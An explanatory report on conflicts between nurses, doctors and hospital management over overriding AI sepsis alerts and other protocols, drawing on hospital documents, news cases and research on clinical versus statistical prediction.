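# Disputes between clinicians and hospital management over overriding AI-driven protocols

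## How an alert becomes an instruction

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians a prediction, warning or recommendation about a particular patient. Older versions warn a doctor who prescribes two drugs that interact badly. Newer ones estimate the chance that a patient will fall, deteriorate or develop a serious infection. When the estimate crosses a threshold that hospital staff have chosen, the software shows an alert. Many hospitals attach a protocol to the alert, a fixed set of steps for staff to take. A clinician who decides against those steps overrides the protocol. Some hospitals make the protocol a mandate, backed by discipline or performance measurement, and an override can then turn into a dispute with management.

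The best-documented disputes concern sepsis. Munson Healthcare's *Sepsis for ED and Hospital Nurses* (2024), an instruction sheet from a Michigan hospital group, defines sepsis as life-threatening organ dysfunction resulting from the body's disordered response to an infection. Its early signs, such as fever, a fast pulse and confusion, also occur in many other illnesses. Every hour of delay in treatment lowers the odds of survival, according to epocrates' *FDA clears first AI tool to flag sepsis before clinicians can* (2026), a news summary for doctors. About 1.7 million American adults develop sepsis each year, and at least 350,000 of them die in hospital or are discharged to hospice care, according to federal figures quoted in Hatfield's *How a Sepsis Protocol Is Changing Care Delivery for ED Nurses* (2025).

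Most American hospitals now use predictive AI. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports a share of 69%, based on usable answers from 2,203 hospitals in a 2025 survey (one sentence of the results gives 66%, but the table and conclusion both give 69%). About 70% reported predicting risks for inpatients, the category that includes sepsis detection, and 41% used AI to recommend treatments. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 71% used predictive AI in 2024, up from 66% in 2023. The apparent dip from 71% to 69% is probably due to differences in method. Chang and colleagues excluded hospitals that answered "don't know" and counted only models built into the electronic record, while Richwine and colleagues treated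 "don't know" as non-use and also counted models outside the record.

Use varies widely between hospitals. In 2024, 86% of hospitals in multi-hospital systems had predictive AI, compared with 37% of independent hospitals. Among customers of Epic, the leading health record vendor, the share was 90%, compared with 50% among all other hospitals. Neither set of figures shows how many hospitals require staff to act on the predictions. The 2025 questionnaire covered what hospitals use the software for and who built it, but not what a nurse must do when an alert appears.

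### From the patient record to the order

*Revolutionizing Sepsis Management* (2024), from the Louisiana hospital system Ochsner Health, gives the fullest public account of the path from alert to instruction. It is an entry for an industry award, so its claims of success need some caution, but it describes the mechanics frankly.

Ochsner uses Epic's sepsis model, a logistic regression, which is a formula that weighs many inputs to produce a single score. It uses 79 variables from the patient's record, including vital signs, laboratory results, existing diagnoses, current medicines and any tubes or devices in the body. The software recalculates the score every fifteen minutes. Ochsner cannot change Epic's formula, but its staff could choose the cut points. They ran the model silently for about fifteen months, examined how well various scores separated patients with sepsis from patients without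 it, and chose 10 for "high risk" and 20 for "very high risk". They also excluded some patients, including those in hospice, in intensive care or already on antibiotics.

So the threshold is a management choice. A lower one catches more cases and interrupts more people for nothing.

If a patient crosses the threshold before anyone opens the chart, the chart opens with a coloured panel, orange for high risk and red for very high. If the patient crosses it while a nurse or doctor is working in the chart, a window interrupts them. Anyone who tries to leave the chart without answering the alert gets a reminder and has to respond before exiting. At very high risk, the software also sends a phone notification to the attending doctor and a group of clinicians who specialise in deteriorating patients.

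The protocol's first step is a blood test for lactate, which rises when tissues are short of oxygen. The very-high-risk alert reads "Per system protocol, lactate is required to be ordered", and the software has already selected the order, so one click accepts it. A clinician who does not want the test must choose a button labelled "Cancelling order, disregard protocol". The wording of the high-risk alert depends on how many signs of inflammation the patient shows (temperature, pulse, breathing rate, white blood cells). If there are two or more, the alert directs the clinician to place the orders. If there are fewer, it offers "Sepsis WATCH", under which a nurse takes vital signs every hour for four hours before anyone commits to treatment.

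The lactate test is part of a longer list called the sepsis bundle. Within three hours, the patient should have the lactate test, blood cultures, broad-spectrum antibiotics and, if lactate is high, fluids. Within six hours, patients who need them should also have drugs to support blood pressure, a reassessment of circulation and a second lactate test.

Each of Ochsner's order panels also contains a "phantom order", which marks the orders as placed for suspected sepsis so that analysts can calculate how often staff follow the alert. It also starts a visible timer. The compliance results feed dashboards that run a day behind, where managers can filter bundle compliance by individual doctor. For 2024 Ochsner set targets of 60% for completing the whole bundle and 68% for using the sepsis order panel in emergency departments, with an incentive tied to the panel. When a group of doctors keeps missing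 a step, such as the second lactate, staff discuss it and look for a correction at service-line meetings led by the quality department. Ochsner adds, however, that incentives should never detract from clinical judgement and that nobody should expect 100% compliance.

In the first version of the system in the case study, the alert sent the user to a screening form, and a recommended order appeared only at the end. Ochsner found that this took too many clicks and that some nurses did not feel empowered to order a lactate test. It therefore moved the order into the alert, displayed the vital signs and laboratory values beside it, and rewrote the nurses' guideline to state that ordering the test was appropriate. The new process was quicker, but for most patients it removed the form on which a nurse had worked through the evidence before reaching an order.

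In 2023 Ochsner's analysts noticed a run of lactate orders that staff had placed and then discontinued before anyone drew blood. Ochsner does not report their reasons, but some of this looks like staff overriding the protocol indirectly, by accepting the order to clear the screen and cancelling it later. Management responded by creating Sepsis WATCH, which gave staff a permitted way to hold off.

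### Degrees of compulsion

Other hospitals put more or less pressure on clinicians to follow an alert. Several of the alerts described below use fixed rules, such as two abnormal vital signs plus a sign of organ dysfunction, and involve no learned model. They are still good evidence of how clinicians are compelled to act, because the pressure comes from the protocol and the screen design, and a hospital can use either with any kind of score.

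Northern Light Health, in Maine, has a relatively mild policy. Under its *Possible Adult Sepsis Alerts* (2025), an inpatient nurse who receives an alert notifies the provider (a doctor, nurse practitioner or physician assistant who can write orders), asks for direction and documents having done so. One click closes the message, but the record keeps the times when the alert fired and when the provider heard about it.

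Nicole Telhiard, chief nursing officer of Our Lady of the Lake Health in Louisiana, told Hatfield that emergency nurses there answer two questions before the protocol starts: whether the patient's mental state has changed, and whether the nurse, using all their expertise, suspects an infection. At Munson Healthcare, by contrast, the alert itself orders three sets of blood tests if the record lacks them, so a nurse who disagrees has to stop something already under way. For suspected sepsis, the nurse must then notify the provider immediately and document the call.

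Repeated alerts also put pressure on clinicians. Under a sepsis guide from Children's Healthcare of Atlanta (2025), the alert returns every fifteen minutes until the nurse documents what the team decided in a "huddle", a short meeting about the patient. During a resuscitation, the nurse can defer the alert for thirty minutes.

Henry Ford Health (2023), in Michigan, uses a standing order, authorised in advance by its sepsis committee, that lets nurses begin tests or treatment without a new order from a doctor. A triage nurse in the emergency department who suspects sepsis may immediately order a listed set of blood tests and tells the provider. If the triage nurse records "no suspicion", the alert clears only for that nurse and then appears for the bedside nurse. It closes for everyone only if the bedside nurse also records "no suspicion".

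The strictest arrangement is the hard stop, a screen that blocks the clinician from proceeding until they take a required step or obtain an exception. UCLA Health's *ED Nurses—Sepsis BPA* (2017) is a one-page instruction sheet for one ("BPA" stands for best practice advisory, Epic's name for an alert). "This BPA is a hard stop and must be addressed", it reads, and it lists three permitted replies:

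| Reply | How long the alert then stays away |
|---|---|
| Will re-screen | 2 hours |
| Severe sepsis bundle in progress | 6 hours |
| Will notify primary nurse | It does not; it keeps returning |

There is no button for "this patient does not have sepsis", so a nurse who believes that has to choose the first reply and repeat the screening. In UCLA's favour, the hard stop therefore required a second look but not treatment. The sheet is also nine years old, and the screen may have changed.

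### Who may decide what

A nurse and a doctor who see the same alert have different powers to override it. The difference starts with scope of practice, meaning what a professional licence allows its holder to do. According to *Nurse-initiated protocols for sepsis* (Collins, 2025), nurses cannot diagnose or write medical orders, but they can start steps that a physician has approved beforehand. At Munson Healthcare, for example, nurses may tick a box for suspected infection, with a note that this does not create a diagnosis, but only providers can order the module that contains the treatment.

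This leaves the bedside nurse mainly with the power to decline to start a test under a standing order, where the screen allows it, or to hold off on carrying out a provider's order and explain why. A doctor can stop the process. Loma Linda University Medical Center's *LLUMC Sepsis Activation Process and Bundle Requirements* tells physicians with no concern about sepsis to click "Do Not Open" beside the set of orders and pick a reason for suspending the alerts. Under University of Toledo's *Sepsis Alert Lactate, Standing Order*, a nurse whose patient meets the screening criteria orders the lactate and messages the physician, and the test goes ahead unless the physician enters an order cancelling it. At Ochsner Health, doctors and nurses see different versions of the alert, and only the doctor's version lists the antibiotics given in the past 36 hours.

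A nurse who needs someone with authority to settle a disagreement usually goes first to the charge nurse, who runs the unit during a shift. The charge nurse can call people to the bedside and press them for an answer but cannot prescribe. Children's Hospital of Philadelphia builds escalation into the alert. When the alert recommends a huddle, the nurse presses a button on the wall, and a critical care doctor in specialist training or a nurse practitioner joins the charge nurse and the bedside nurse to settle the plan. The UCLA and Munson sheets list whom nurses should notify about a possible case, but not whom they can turn to if they think the protocol is wrong.

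Some health systems have added a remote nurse to review sepsis alerts. *Surviving Sepsis With Tele-ICU Surveillance*, published by the American Association of Critical-Care Nurses, describes a health system where busy bedside nurses often dismissed the alerts. Its managers moved the screening to remote critical care nurses. An algorithm cuts a list of 500 patients to 50, and the remote nurse reads those charts. If a patient screens positive, a nurse-driven protocol directs the remote nurse to order the lactate test and then inform the doctor and the bedside staff. A trained person therefore reviews the case before the test is ordered, but the bedside nurse may first hear of the decision after a remote colleague has made it.

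The informatics team builds the alert, and so decides its wording, default settings and exclusions. At Ochsner any employee can propose a change, but two practising doctors who also hold information-technology posts and two quality managers make the final decision. The quality department measures compliance and runs the local sepsis committees. Executives sponsor the programme and approve its targets. The chief quality officer leads the programme at Ochsner, according to the American Hospital Association's *From Alert to Action* (2025). At Our Lady of the Lake a medical executive committee reviews the protocols every year, and federal rules also address who must approve them.

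Chang and colleagues asked hospitals nationally who is accountable for evaluating predictive models. Two-thirds named a committee or task force for predictive AI, 60% named division or department leaders, 55% a designated senior executive and 41% information-technology staff. Three-quarters named more than one. Practising clinicians surely sit on many of the committees, but the people who can change a threshold or reword a button are seldom at the bedside when the alert fires, and the staff who are there can at most make an exception.

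### Why managers fix the steps

Speed is the reason managers give most readily. Collins compares sepsis with stroke and heart attack, for which nurses in many emergency departments already start a scan or a heart tracing before a doctor arrives. If each hour counts, waiting for a physician to read a chart and agree puts the patient at greater risk. Collins is an executive at a company that sells a sepsis test, but the argument does not depend on that.

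Ochsner Health claims that it saved 112 additional lives in 2023. That number is the difference between 842 deaths in one year and 730 in the next, with no comparison group. Ochsner also says that its alerts lead staff to diagnose and document more sepsis, which changes which patients are counted. The drop in deaths is consistent with the view that a fixed protocol saves lives, but also with several other explanations.

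A second motive is variation. The University of Maryland Medical System found that its member hospitals differed in how they identified, evaluated and treated sepsis, and set up a programme to make practice consistent. Anyone responsible for 20 hospitals, some of them with few doctors on at night, can see the attraction. A fixed protocol sets a floor under the care that a patient gets from an inexperienced or exhausted team. (It constrains an expert team equally.)

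Outside measurement adds to the pressure. The federal Medicare agency scores hospitals on the sepsis bundle and publishes the scores, as Henry Ford Health reminds its nurses. New York State also has its own sepsis rules. Ochsner reports that the measure began to affect its Medicare payments in 2024, and this led directly to its compliance target for that year. *PHS Sepsis Best Practice Alert (BPA) Criteria and Logic*, from Partners HealthCare in Massachusetts, states that the alerts exist mainly to raise awareness of sepsis and improve compliance with the bundles "when appropriate". A hospital in this position has a reason to want the bundle completed that is separate from whether it helps the individual patient.

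Exposure to lawsuits is harder to document, because hospitals rarely cite it as a reason for a protocol. But a record that shows an alert at two in the morning and no antibiotics until seven is hard to explain to a jury, and showing that staff followed a protocol gives the hospital some defence. One slide in Ochsner's case study has a stamp claiming legal privilege under patient-safety and peer-review law, so somebody there had litigation in mind. Following the software can also expose a hospital to lawsuits. The California Assembly's *AB 2575* (2026), an analysis of a bill on decision support, describes a clause that would stop a hospital from escaping liability by arguing that the clinician should have overridden the software.

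### Disputing the prediction and disputing the action

A clinician who overrides an alert may be making one of two claims. The first is that the prediction is wrong and the patient does not have sepsis. This will often be correct. Collins points out that influenza, pancreatitis, a clot in the lung and heart failure can all look like sepsis, and Partners HealthCare told its staff that the alerts would "certainly flag some patients who do not actually have sepsis".

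The other claim disputes the action: the prescribed step is wrong for this patient, whether or not the prediction is right. Collins gives the example of a rapid infusion of fluid, which is standard in sepsis but can kill a patient in cardiogenic shock, where the heart can't pump enough blood. If such a patient also has a serious infection, the alert is accurate, but a nurse who objects to the fluid may still be right.

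A more accurate model will reduce the number of disputes over predictions, but it will not help resolve a dispute over the action, which depends on the protocol and on what else is wrong with the patient. Predictions are also easier to check afterwards. Laboratory results and the final diagnosis usually show within days whether the patient had sepsis, but nobody can observe what would have happened to the same patient without the fluid.

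Hospital screens do a poor job of separating objections to the prediction from objections to the test it triggers. Henry Ford's nurses can record "no suspicion of sepsis", which covers only the prediction. Ochsner's "disregard protocol" button suits an objection to the test better than an objection to the diagnosis, though Ochsner's very-high-risk alert also lets a clinician record that the patient is not being treated for sepsis. On a dashboard that tracks the percentage of alerts followed by a lactate order, declining the test for a sound reason of either kind lowers the score as much as forgetting to order it.

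The later steps of the protocol also carry more risk. In most of the hospitals described here, the steps that nurses must take on their own are a blood test and a phone call, and a mistaken blood test does the patient little harm. Antibiotics and large volumes of fluid can do real harm, and they generally need a provider's order. Once that order exists, a nurse who objects is challenging a doctor's instruction rather than declining a prompt on a screen, while a timer runs and a compliance report is due the next day.

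## Disputes reported from hospitals and advice lines

Journalists have followed a few of these objections, all made by nurses, from the alert to the outcome. The employers usually described their rules as less strict than the nurses did.

### A blood test for a leukaemia patient

In June 2023, the Wall Street Journal reported on Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento, California. Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI* summarises the story. When an alert flagged one of Beebe's patients for sepsis, she was sure it was wrong because the patient had leukaemia, which she believed the algorithm did not account for. Her explanation is plausible because leukaemia disturbs the white blood cell count, one of the readings that sepsis alerts commonly use.

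She said hospital rules required nurses to follow the protocol once the system had flagged a patient. She needed a doctor's approval to override it, and she said she could be disciplined if she was wrong. So she drew the blood, although this could expose the patient to infection and add to his costs. The test was negative for sepsis.

UC Davis gave the Journal a different account of the policy, saying that it recommends drawing blood after a sepsis alert but does not require it. It said a nurse who feels strongly that a blood draw makes no sense for a patient should use clinical judgement and contact the physician. Nurses who override an algorithm are disciplined, it said, only if they do something "blatantly against standards of care".

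In both versions, a nurse who disagrees calls a doctor. They differ mainly over how much she has to fear. A nurse at the bedside can't easily tell whether her managers would call a missed case of sepsis blatant. If she skips the test and the patient does have sepsis, the record will show an alert and her decision to ignore it. Drawing the blood carries almost no risk for her. A policy that management regards as advice can therefore work as a mandate even if no one enforces it.

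The negative result supports Beebe's view of the prediction, though blood tests miss some infections. It doesn't show that the rule was bad. Infection is especially dangerous for people with leukaemia, and a hospital might reasonably want the test even when an experienced nurse thinks sepsis is unlikely. Whether that is sensible depends on how often nurses as sure as Beebe was are wrong, which we can't learn from her case.

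Other clinicians warned the Journal that nurses who are punished for overriding the software will come to rely on it more. Jeff Breslin, who has trained nurses for years at Sparrow Hospital in Lansing, Michigan, said newer nurses often trust the algorithm over their own observations. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own judgement would have been better.

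### Fluids for a dialysis patient

Adam Hart has worked for 14 years at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, part of the Dignity Health group. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, published in early 2026, describes a shift a few years earlier when he was helping in the emergency department. An ambulance brought in an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure, and a sepsis flag appeared while Hart was listening to the crew's report. The charge nurse told him to put her in a room immediately, take her vital signs and start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required, but Hart disputed the action.

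When Hart examined the woman, he saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. These tubes connect patients with failing kidneys to a machine that cleans the blood. Her kidneys could not clear enough fluid, and Hart warned that the standard infusion might end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to give it anyway because of the alert, and he refused. A doctor who overheard the argument ordered dopamine, a drug that raises blood pressure, instead of the fluids.

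The Associated Press had told the same story in March 2025, in an article that ran as the Indianapolis Business Journal's *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back*. The two accounts agree about the alert, the protocol, the failing kidneys and the doctor's intervention, but they differ on other details:

| | Associated Press | Scientific American |
|---|---|---|
| Hart's response to the protocol | He raised a concern; the story mentions no refusal | He warned the charge nurse, then refused |
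| The danger he saw | Overloading the kidneys | Fluid in the lungs |
| Treatment after the doctor stepped in | A slow infusion of fluids | Dopamine, with no added volume |

The difference in treatment matters most. Hart's objection to the protocol concerned dose and speed if the doctor ordered fluids at a slower rate, but if the doctor withheld them, the protocol had called for the wrong treatment. Both reporters may be describing the same treatment, since nurses give dopamine as a drip diluted in a small amount of fluid. The refusal matters too, because refusing a charge nurse's instruction can put a job at risk, whereas nurses raise concerns every day. Neither story mentions discipline.

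Both accounts seem to rest on Hart's memory, and neither quotes the charge nurse or the doctor. A hospital spokesperson told Scientific American that the hospital could not comment on a specific case, and that AI "supports, not supersedes" its staff's judgement. Neither story names the software or reports whether the woman had sepsis or what happened to her afterwards. The alert may well have been accurate. The best evidence in Hart's favour is that a doctor who could prescribe heard the objection and changed the treatment.

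The doctor was within earshot partly by luck. Hart would normally have taken a disagreement to the charge nurse, but the charge nurse was the one insisting on the protocol. He could still have gone to find a doctor, but that would have taken time and some nerve, with a very sick patient in front of him and a colleague telling him to hurry.

Hart also knew about the patient's catheter, which the alert may not have taken into account. Ziad Obermeyer, a health policy professor at the University of California, Berkeley, told Scientific American that models mostly analyse electronic records and will never have all the information a clinician has, such as how a patient walks or answers questions. A catheter is easier to record than either of those, so better software might have caught this problem, at least in a patient whose history was already on file.

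### Kaiser Permanente's advice lines

Nurses on telephone advice lines can't physically examine callers. Kaiser Permanente, a health insurer and hospital operator that serves more than 9 million Californians, employs advice-line nurses to decide whether callers need advice, an appointment or an emergency room. Its *Nursing Report 2018* (2019) lists 915 nurses and 3.5 million patient calls. A nurse quoted in the report said staff could escalate a difficult call by bringing a call-centre doctor into the conversation.

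In The Markup's *Kaiser Permanente nurses say technology is making their jobs — and patient care — worse* (2026), seven current and former nurses said that managers routinely criticise nurses who spend more than 15 minutes on a call, or summon them to performance meetings, and that call length counts towards a monthly score. Software also tries to predict each day whether a nurse is being unproductive. Nurses are instructed to keep to a script and give no more than two or three pieces of advice.

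Pa Vue, an advice nurse and union representative, said she had seen nurses receive lower scores for using their professional opinion to override the software's recommendation. Nurses also lost points for booking an appointment without consulting a doctor. Her own score fell once because she repeated advice to a patient with unusual symptoms and possible heart trouble. Vue's account is the most direct report of a penalty for overriding, but The Markup does not give the kind of details that make Beebe's and Hart's cases useful: what the software recommended, what the nurses did instead and what happened to the patients. The software may not have used AI, since telephone triage can run on a fixed tree of questions.

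Nurses faced the same pressure on two other calls in which no recommendation was in dispute. Raquel Alvarez Sanchez, a nurse and union steward, stayed on the line for more than an hour with a suicidal man until the police reached him, knowing that the call would hurt her average call time for weeks. Another nurse, who asked for anonymity, wanted to comfort an elderly woman who had just learned that she had terminal cancer, but cut the conversation short because she feared a reprimand for leaving the script. Sanchez said that she had not seen Kaiser fire anyone for long calls.

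Kaiser denies the central claim. A spokesperson said that the company "does not use Average Handle Time to assess agent performance" and that people review and oversee any tools used in its contact centres. But the magazine of National Nurses United, the largest American nurses' union, describes a memo headed "Verbal warning—Workflow Optimization" in which a Kaiser manager criticised a nurse because her calls ran longer than the regional average and she took fewer of them per hour. The memo is hard to reconcile with the denial unless Kaiser has since changed its practice. However, it concerns one nurse and doesn't show how common such warnings were.

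In summer 2024 Kaiser began testing an AI tool that rated empathy and tone in the voices of nurses and patients, according to nurses who spoke to The Markup. One said it "would grade us wrong all the time". Nurses circulated a petition defending patients' privacy and nurses' right to use professional judgement. The tests ended that November, though union representatives heard that managers might bring the tool back. Kaiser declined to answer questions about it. The tool made no treatment recommendations for nurses to override, but it could still have discouraged them from using their own judgement, because nurses who expect a machine to grade everything they say have a reason to keep to approved wording.

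It is not known whether any of this harms patients. The nurses rarely learn what happens after a caller hangs up. A public records request in 2024 found no patient complaints to the state regulator about call times at Kaiser. This is only weak evidence in Kaiser's favour, because callers can't tell when a nurse has left something out to save two minutes.

### The death of Ken Flach

One call to the advice line led to a public finding. On 7 March 2018, Christina Flach called an advice nurse, Cynthia Girtz, about her husband Ken, a 54-year-old former Wimbledon doubles champion. According to Professional Negligence Law Reporter's *Failure to refer patient to emergency room* (2022), she told Girtz that he had had six days of weakness, wheezing, burning in the chest and orange-coloured mucus. Girtz booked a telephone appointment with a doctor, which took place about four hours later and lasted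 roughly three minutes. The doctor attributed the symptoms to an upper respiratory infection and recommended rest, nasal rinses and a cough suppressant.

The next day Christina Flach drove her husband to a Kaiser emergency room, where doctors found pneumonia, failing lungs and kidneys, and septic shock. He died on 12 March. The family claimed that Girtz should have contacted the on-call advice doctor or sent Flach to an emergency room, and that the doctor should have arranged an X-ray that day. In February 2022 an arbitrator awarded them $2.885 million. According to the family's press release, *Kaiser Permanente Found Responsible for Death of Two-Time Wimbledon Champion Ken Flach* (24-7PressRelease, 2022), the arbitrator found that the nurse's and the doctor's handling of the calls both fell below the acceptable standard of care.

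In KTVU's *California widow wins $3M after tennis star husband dies of sepsis*, Kaiser replied that a sepsis "countdown" begins when at-risk patients enter the hospital or show signs of the condition. The reply did not address the calls, and Flach was at home on the telephone when a countdown might have helped him.

None of these three accounts describes the script or software that Girtz was using, so it is unclear what the case shows about overrides. Flach's death may be an example of harm from following a script that led Girtz to a telephone appointment and that she should have overridden, or of harm from overriding a script that called for an emergency room. The script may also have left the choice to Girtz. The award establishes only that the care was inadequate and that Kaiser had to pay for it.

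Jury Verdict Alert's *Doe v. Kaiser* records a $2.74 million award in an earlier arbitration, in 2015, over the death of a mother of two young children. She had called the advice line repeatedly with symptoms resembling pneumonia, but doctors did not see her until it was too late. The summary also mentions no script or override. Still, both cases show why a manager might want firm rules for telephone triage. A rule that sent every caller with certain symptoms to be examined might have saved these two patients, though it would have overruled some nurses' judgement.

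### Alerts that staff must check

Kaiser's hospitals use AI to search electronic records for patients at risk of getting worse. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse in Modesto, California, also serves on his hospital's rapid-response team, which is called when a patient suddenly deteriorates. He told Scientific American that a centralised monitoring team sends alerts to the bedside, where hospital policy requires staff to evaluate each one. He estimated that about half are false positives and said that checking them draws nurses away from patients already known to be at high risk.

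This policy requires nurses to check on the patient but not to give any particular treatment. Kaiser said in a statement that decisions remain with care teams, and nothing in Mitchell's account contradicts that. He objects to the time the checks take. If his estimate is right, about 50% of the alerts are correct (their positive predictive value). Some hospitals would be pleased with that rate, since half of the checks would find a patient in real trouble. The burden of these checks depends on how many alerts arrive on a shift, how long each check takes and what the nurse leaves undone meanwhile. Mitchell gives no figures for these, and his 50% estimate is an impression rather than a count.

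Kaiser also said that it rigorously tests its monitoring systems and continuously watches their performance. It gave similar assurances in 2024, when about 200 members of the California Nurses Association protested outside its San Francisco hospital (KQED, 2024). In a statement quoted in 404 Media's *Nurses protest AI automation*, Kaiser said that "AI does not replace human assessment". The policy Mitchell describes may be consistent with that statement, since it requires a human assessment every time, even when the nurse believes that another patient needs the assessment more.

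UC Davis had a similar problem with a monitoring device and eventually stopped using it. In 2023 it introduced the BioButton, a small sensor worn on the chest, in the unit where Beebe worked with bone marrow transplant patients. The sensor continuously tracked heart rate, temperature and breathing and sent an alert when they changed. Beebe thought the alerts were vague, and when she followed up on them she often found nothing wrong.

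Beebe had raised doubts before the launch. As a union representative, she used a clause in the nurses' contract to request a formal discussion with management. Nurses asked there how well the sensor worked on different body types and how fast they had to respond to it. She says the managers had few clear answers but told the nurses that the device could help detect bleeding in the brain early. She objected that changes in heart rate, temperature and breathing come late in this kind of stroke, and that the sensor could not detect earlier signs such as slurred speech or difficulty waking the patient.

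UC Davis stopped using the BioButton after about a year. Beebe attributes this to nurses catching deterioration in the sickest patients much faster than the device did. UC Davis said that it had tested the device alongside its existing monitors and that the alerts offered no clear advantage over them. The two explanations are compatible, though only Beebe credits the nurses. Management could make a fair comparison because the existing monitors kept running and the nurses kept using their own judgement throughout the trial. If the hospital had made nurses act on the sensor alone, it would have been much harder to discover that they didn't need it.

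Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, sides with nurses on how hospitals should develop such tools. He told Scientific American that he had staffed his team with doctors and no nurses until the chief nursing officer objected. His advice now is to ask nurses first and, "if the doctor and nurse disagree, believe the nurse". He was talking about designing software, so a hospital could follow his advice without letting nurses overrule doctors on treatment.

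### A composite nurse

*AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026) describes a wider range of conflicts. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, published the study in November 2026. It opens with a nurse called Susan working a night shift against her wishes because nobody on the staff could override the AI scheduling system. A virtual nurse interrupts her in one patient's room and sends her to check on another who might fall. She also corrects chart summaries and orders written by AI. An older man throws a shoe at a screen showing an AI nurse that was supposed to explain his discharge.

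Wells and Park say that Susan is fictional and that her day is a composite of real nurses' experiences. They built their inventory of AI tools from focus groups, industry and news sources, and comments at a workshop. Susan's shift therefore illustrates the kinds of conflict that nurses talk about, but it has no hospital, date or patient that anyone could check, and it combines into one night events that may have happened to several people over several years.

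Some of her experiences resemble documented cases. The virtual nurse's interruption is similar to the alerts from Kaiser's monitoring team. Mount Sinai Hospital in New York uses an AI agent called Sofiya to phone patients before heart procedures. The unit's director told Scientific American that it had saved more than 200 nursing hours in five months. Denash Forbes, a nurse there for 37 years, testified to the New York City Council in November 2025 that nurses still had to check Sofiya's work. The scheduling dispute would involve a different kind of override because the software determines who is at work and doesn't assess patients, though it could still affect every patient on the ward.

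Wells and Park also argue that hospitals often expect nurses to use untested tools without guidance on who is responsible for errors. They cite a survey by National Nurses United and a Scientific American article from February 2026, probably the one that includes Hart's and Beebe's stories. Their claim is therefore not fully independent of the cases above, and a reader of all these publications could easily count the same few nurses several times.

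### Which disputes reach the press

Beebe appears in the Journal's sepsis story, the Associated Press article and the BioButton case. She, Sanchez and Vue are all union representatives, as is Charlotte Capulong, who helped organise nurses against the tone-scoring tool. National Nurses United has taken a more adversarial position on AI than most American unions, according to Tech Policy Press' *The nurses union breaking ranks to fight AI in hospitals*, and its members have campaigned for a say over these tools while Kaiser's nurses prepared for contract talks. This does not make their accounts false, and union representatives see more disputes than most nurses because they attend colleagues' performance meetings. But they mainly meet nurses in trouble, and seldom those who were glad they followed an alert.

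Hospitals are also limited in how they can reply, because privacy rules generally stop them from discussing a patient's care in public and they usually keep internal reviews of errors confidential. Hart's hospital could offer only a general statement about AI. If its records showed that the woman had needed the fluids, readers would probably not find out.

Nurses who wrongly override an alert have a strong reason not to report it, because they know a mistake can lead to a criminal conviction as well as the loss of a job. The Hospitalist's *Why nurses are raging and quitting after the RaDonda Vaught verdict* describes the anger that followed the conviction of a Tennessee nurse over a fatal drug mix-up in 2017, though that case did not involve AI. A harmful override is more likely to come to light when a family sues, but the Flach case shows that the public record of an award may contain little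 about what was on the clinician's screen.

The disputes described here are therefore good evidence that nurses and managers come into conflict over these protocols, and of how a recommendation can feel compulsory to the person who receives it. They can't show how common such conflicts are. They also can't show how often the clinician is wrong, because a nurse who dismisses an alert for a patient who then dies of sepsis is unlikely to tell a reporter about it.

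## When discretion does better than a fixed rule

A fixed rule can be more accurate on average than skilled human judgement and still give the wrong answer for many individual patients. Psychologists compared the two decades before hospitals had predictive software, and mostly found that the rules did better.

### Formulas against experts

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published a book about two ways of predicting how a person will behave or fare. In the clinical method, an expert thinks over the facts, perhaps talks to colleagues, and makes a judgement. In the statistical method, someone enters the facts into a formula and takes the result as the prediction. Meehl reviewed the few comparisons available at the time and found that the formulas nearly always did at least as well.

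Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative efficiency of informal (subjective, impressionistic) and formal (mechanical, algorithmic) prediction procedures*, collected 136 comparisons across a wide range of outcomes, and again the formula was almost always equal or superior. A later meta-analysis of 67 studies of predictions by mental health practitioners found a modest advantage for statistical methods, with a 13% gain in accuracy in its most stringent set of studies. The usual explanation is that people are good at gathering information and worse at combining it. A nurse may notice that a patient is confused, breathing fast and slightly feverish, but give those signs more weight on a quiet afternoon than at the end of a night shift, whereas a sepsis score always gives them the same weight.

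A clinician who receives an alert has the formula's result as well as her own observations, but Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl argued in *Science* in 1989 that experts with both often do worse than the formula alone. Experts who may depart from a formula find too many exceptions, and their wrong corrections outnumber their right ones. They can easily think of a reason why this patient is different, and they may never find out that the reason was a bad one. Managers who want a mandate can therefore grant that their clinicians are competent and argue only that competent people see exceptions too readily.

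The research applies imperfectly to a hospital ward. In many of the comparisons, the expert and the formula had the same facts, but a nurse can also see and question the patient. A formula that does well in one population may do badly in another, such as patients in a cancer unit. The studies tested predictions, whereas a protocol also prescribes what to do about them.

### The broken leg

Meehl himself described a case in which anyone should abandon a formula. Suppose a formula based on a professor's age, subject and personality gives a 90% chance that he will go to the cinema tonight. Then his doctor reports that he has just broken his leg. The formula doesn't account for the injury because so few people in the data had a broken leg, so it would be unreasonable to stick to 90%.

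A broken leg is easy to verify and makes it almost certain that the professor will stay in. A feeling that he has seemed tired lately is hard to verify and leaves the question open. Clinicians' reasons for overriding a protocol range between these extremes. Melissa Beebe objected that her patient had leukaemia, which could be verified, but people with leukaemia also get serious infections, so the prediction could still have been right. Adam Hart noticed a dialysis catheter, which was closer to a broken leg, though it counted against giving fluids rather than against the diagnosis.

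If an exception keeps recurring, the hospital can write it into the rule, as Ochsner did when it excluded patients already on antibiotics. That is usually better than relying on each nurse to remember it. But no list of exclusions can cover every odd combination of illnesses. Even a hospital that permits overrides only for "broken legs" gives its staff some discretion, because someone at the bedside has to judge whether an unlisted fact is decisive.

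### How sure a clinician has to be

Simple arithmetic shows when an override is worth the risk. Let q be the clinician's probability that the patient has the condition, D the harm of delaying treatment that the patient needs, and c the harm of treating a patient who doesn't need it. Overriding does harm only if the patient has the condition, so its expected harm is qD. Complying does harm only if the patient doesn't have it, so its expected harm is (1 − q)c. Overriding is better when

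qD < (1 − q)c, or equivalently q < c/(c + D).

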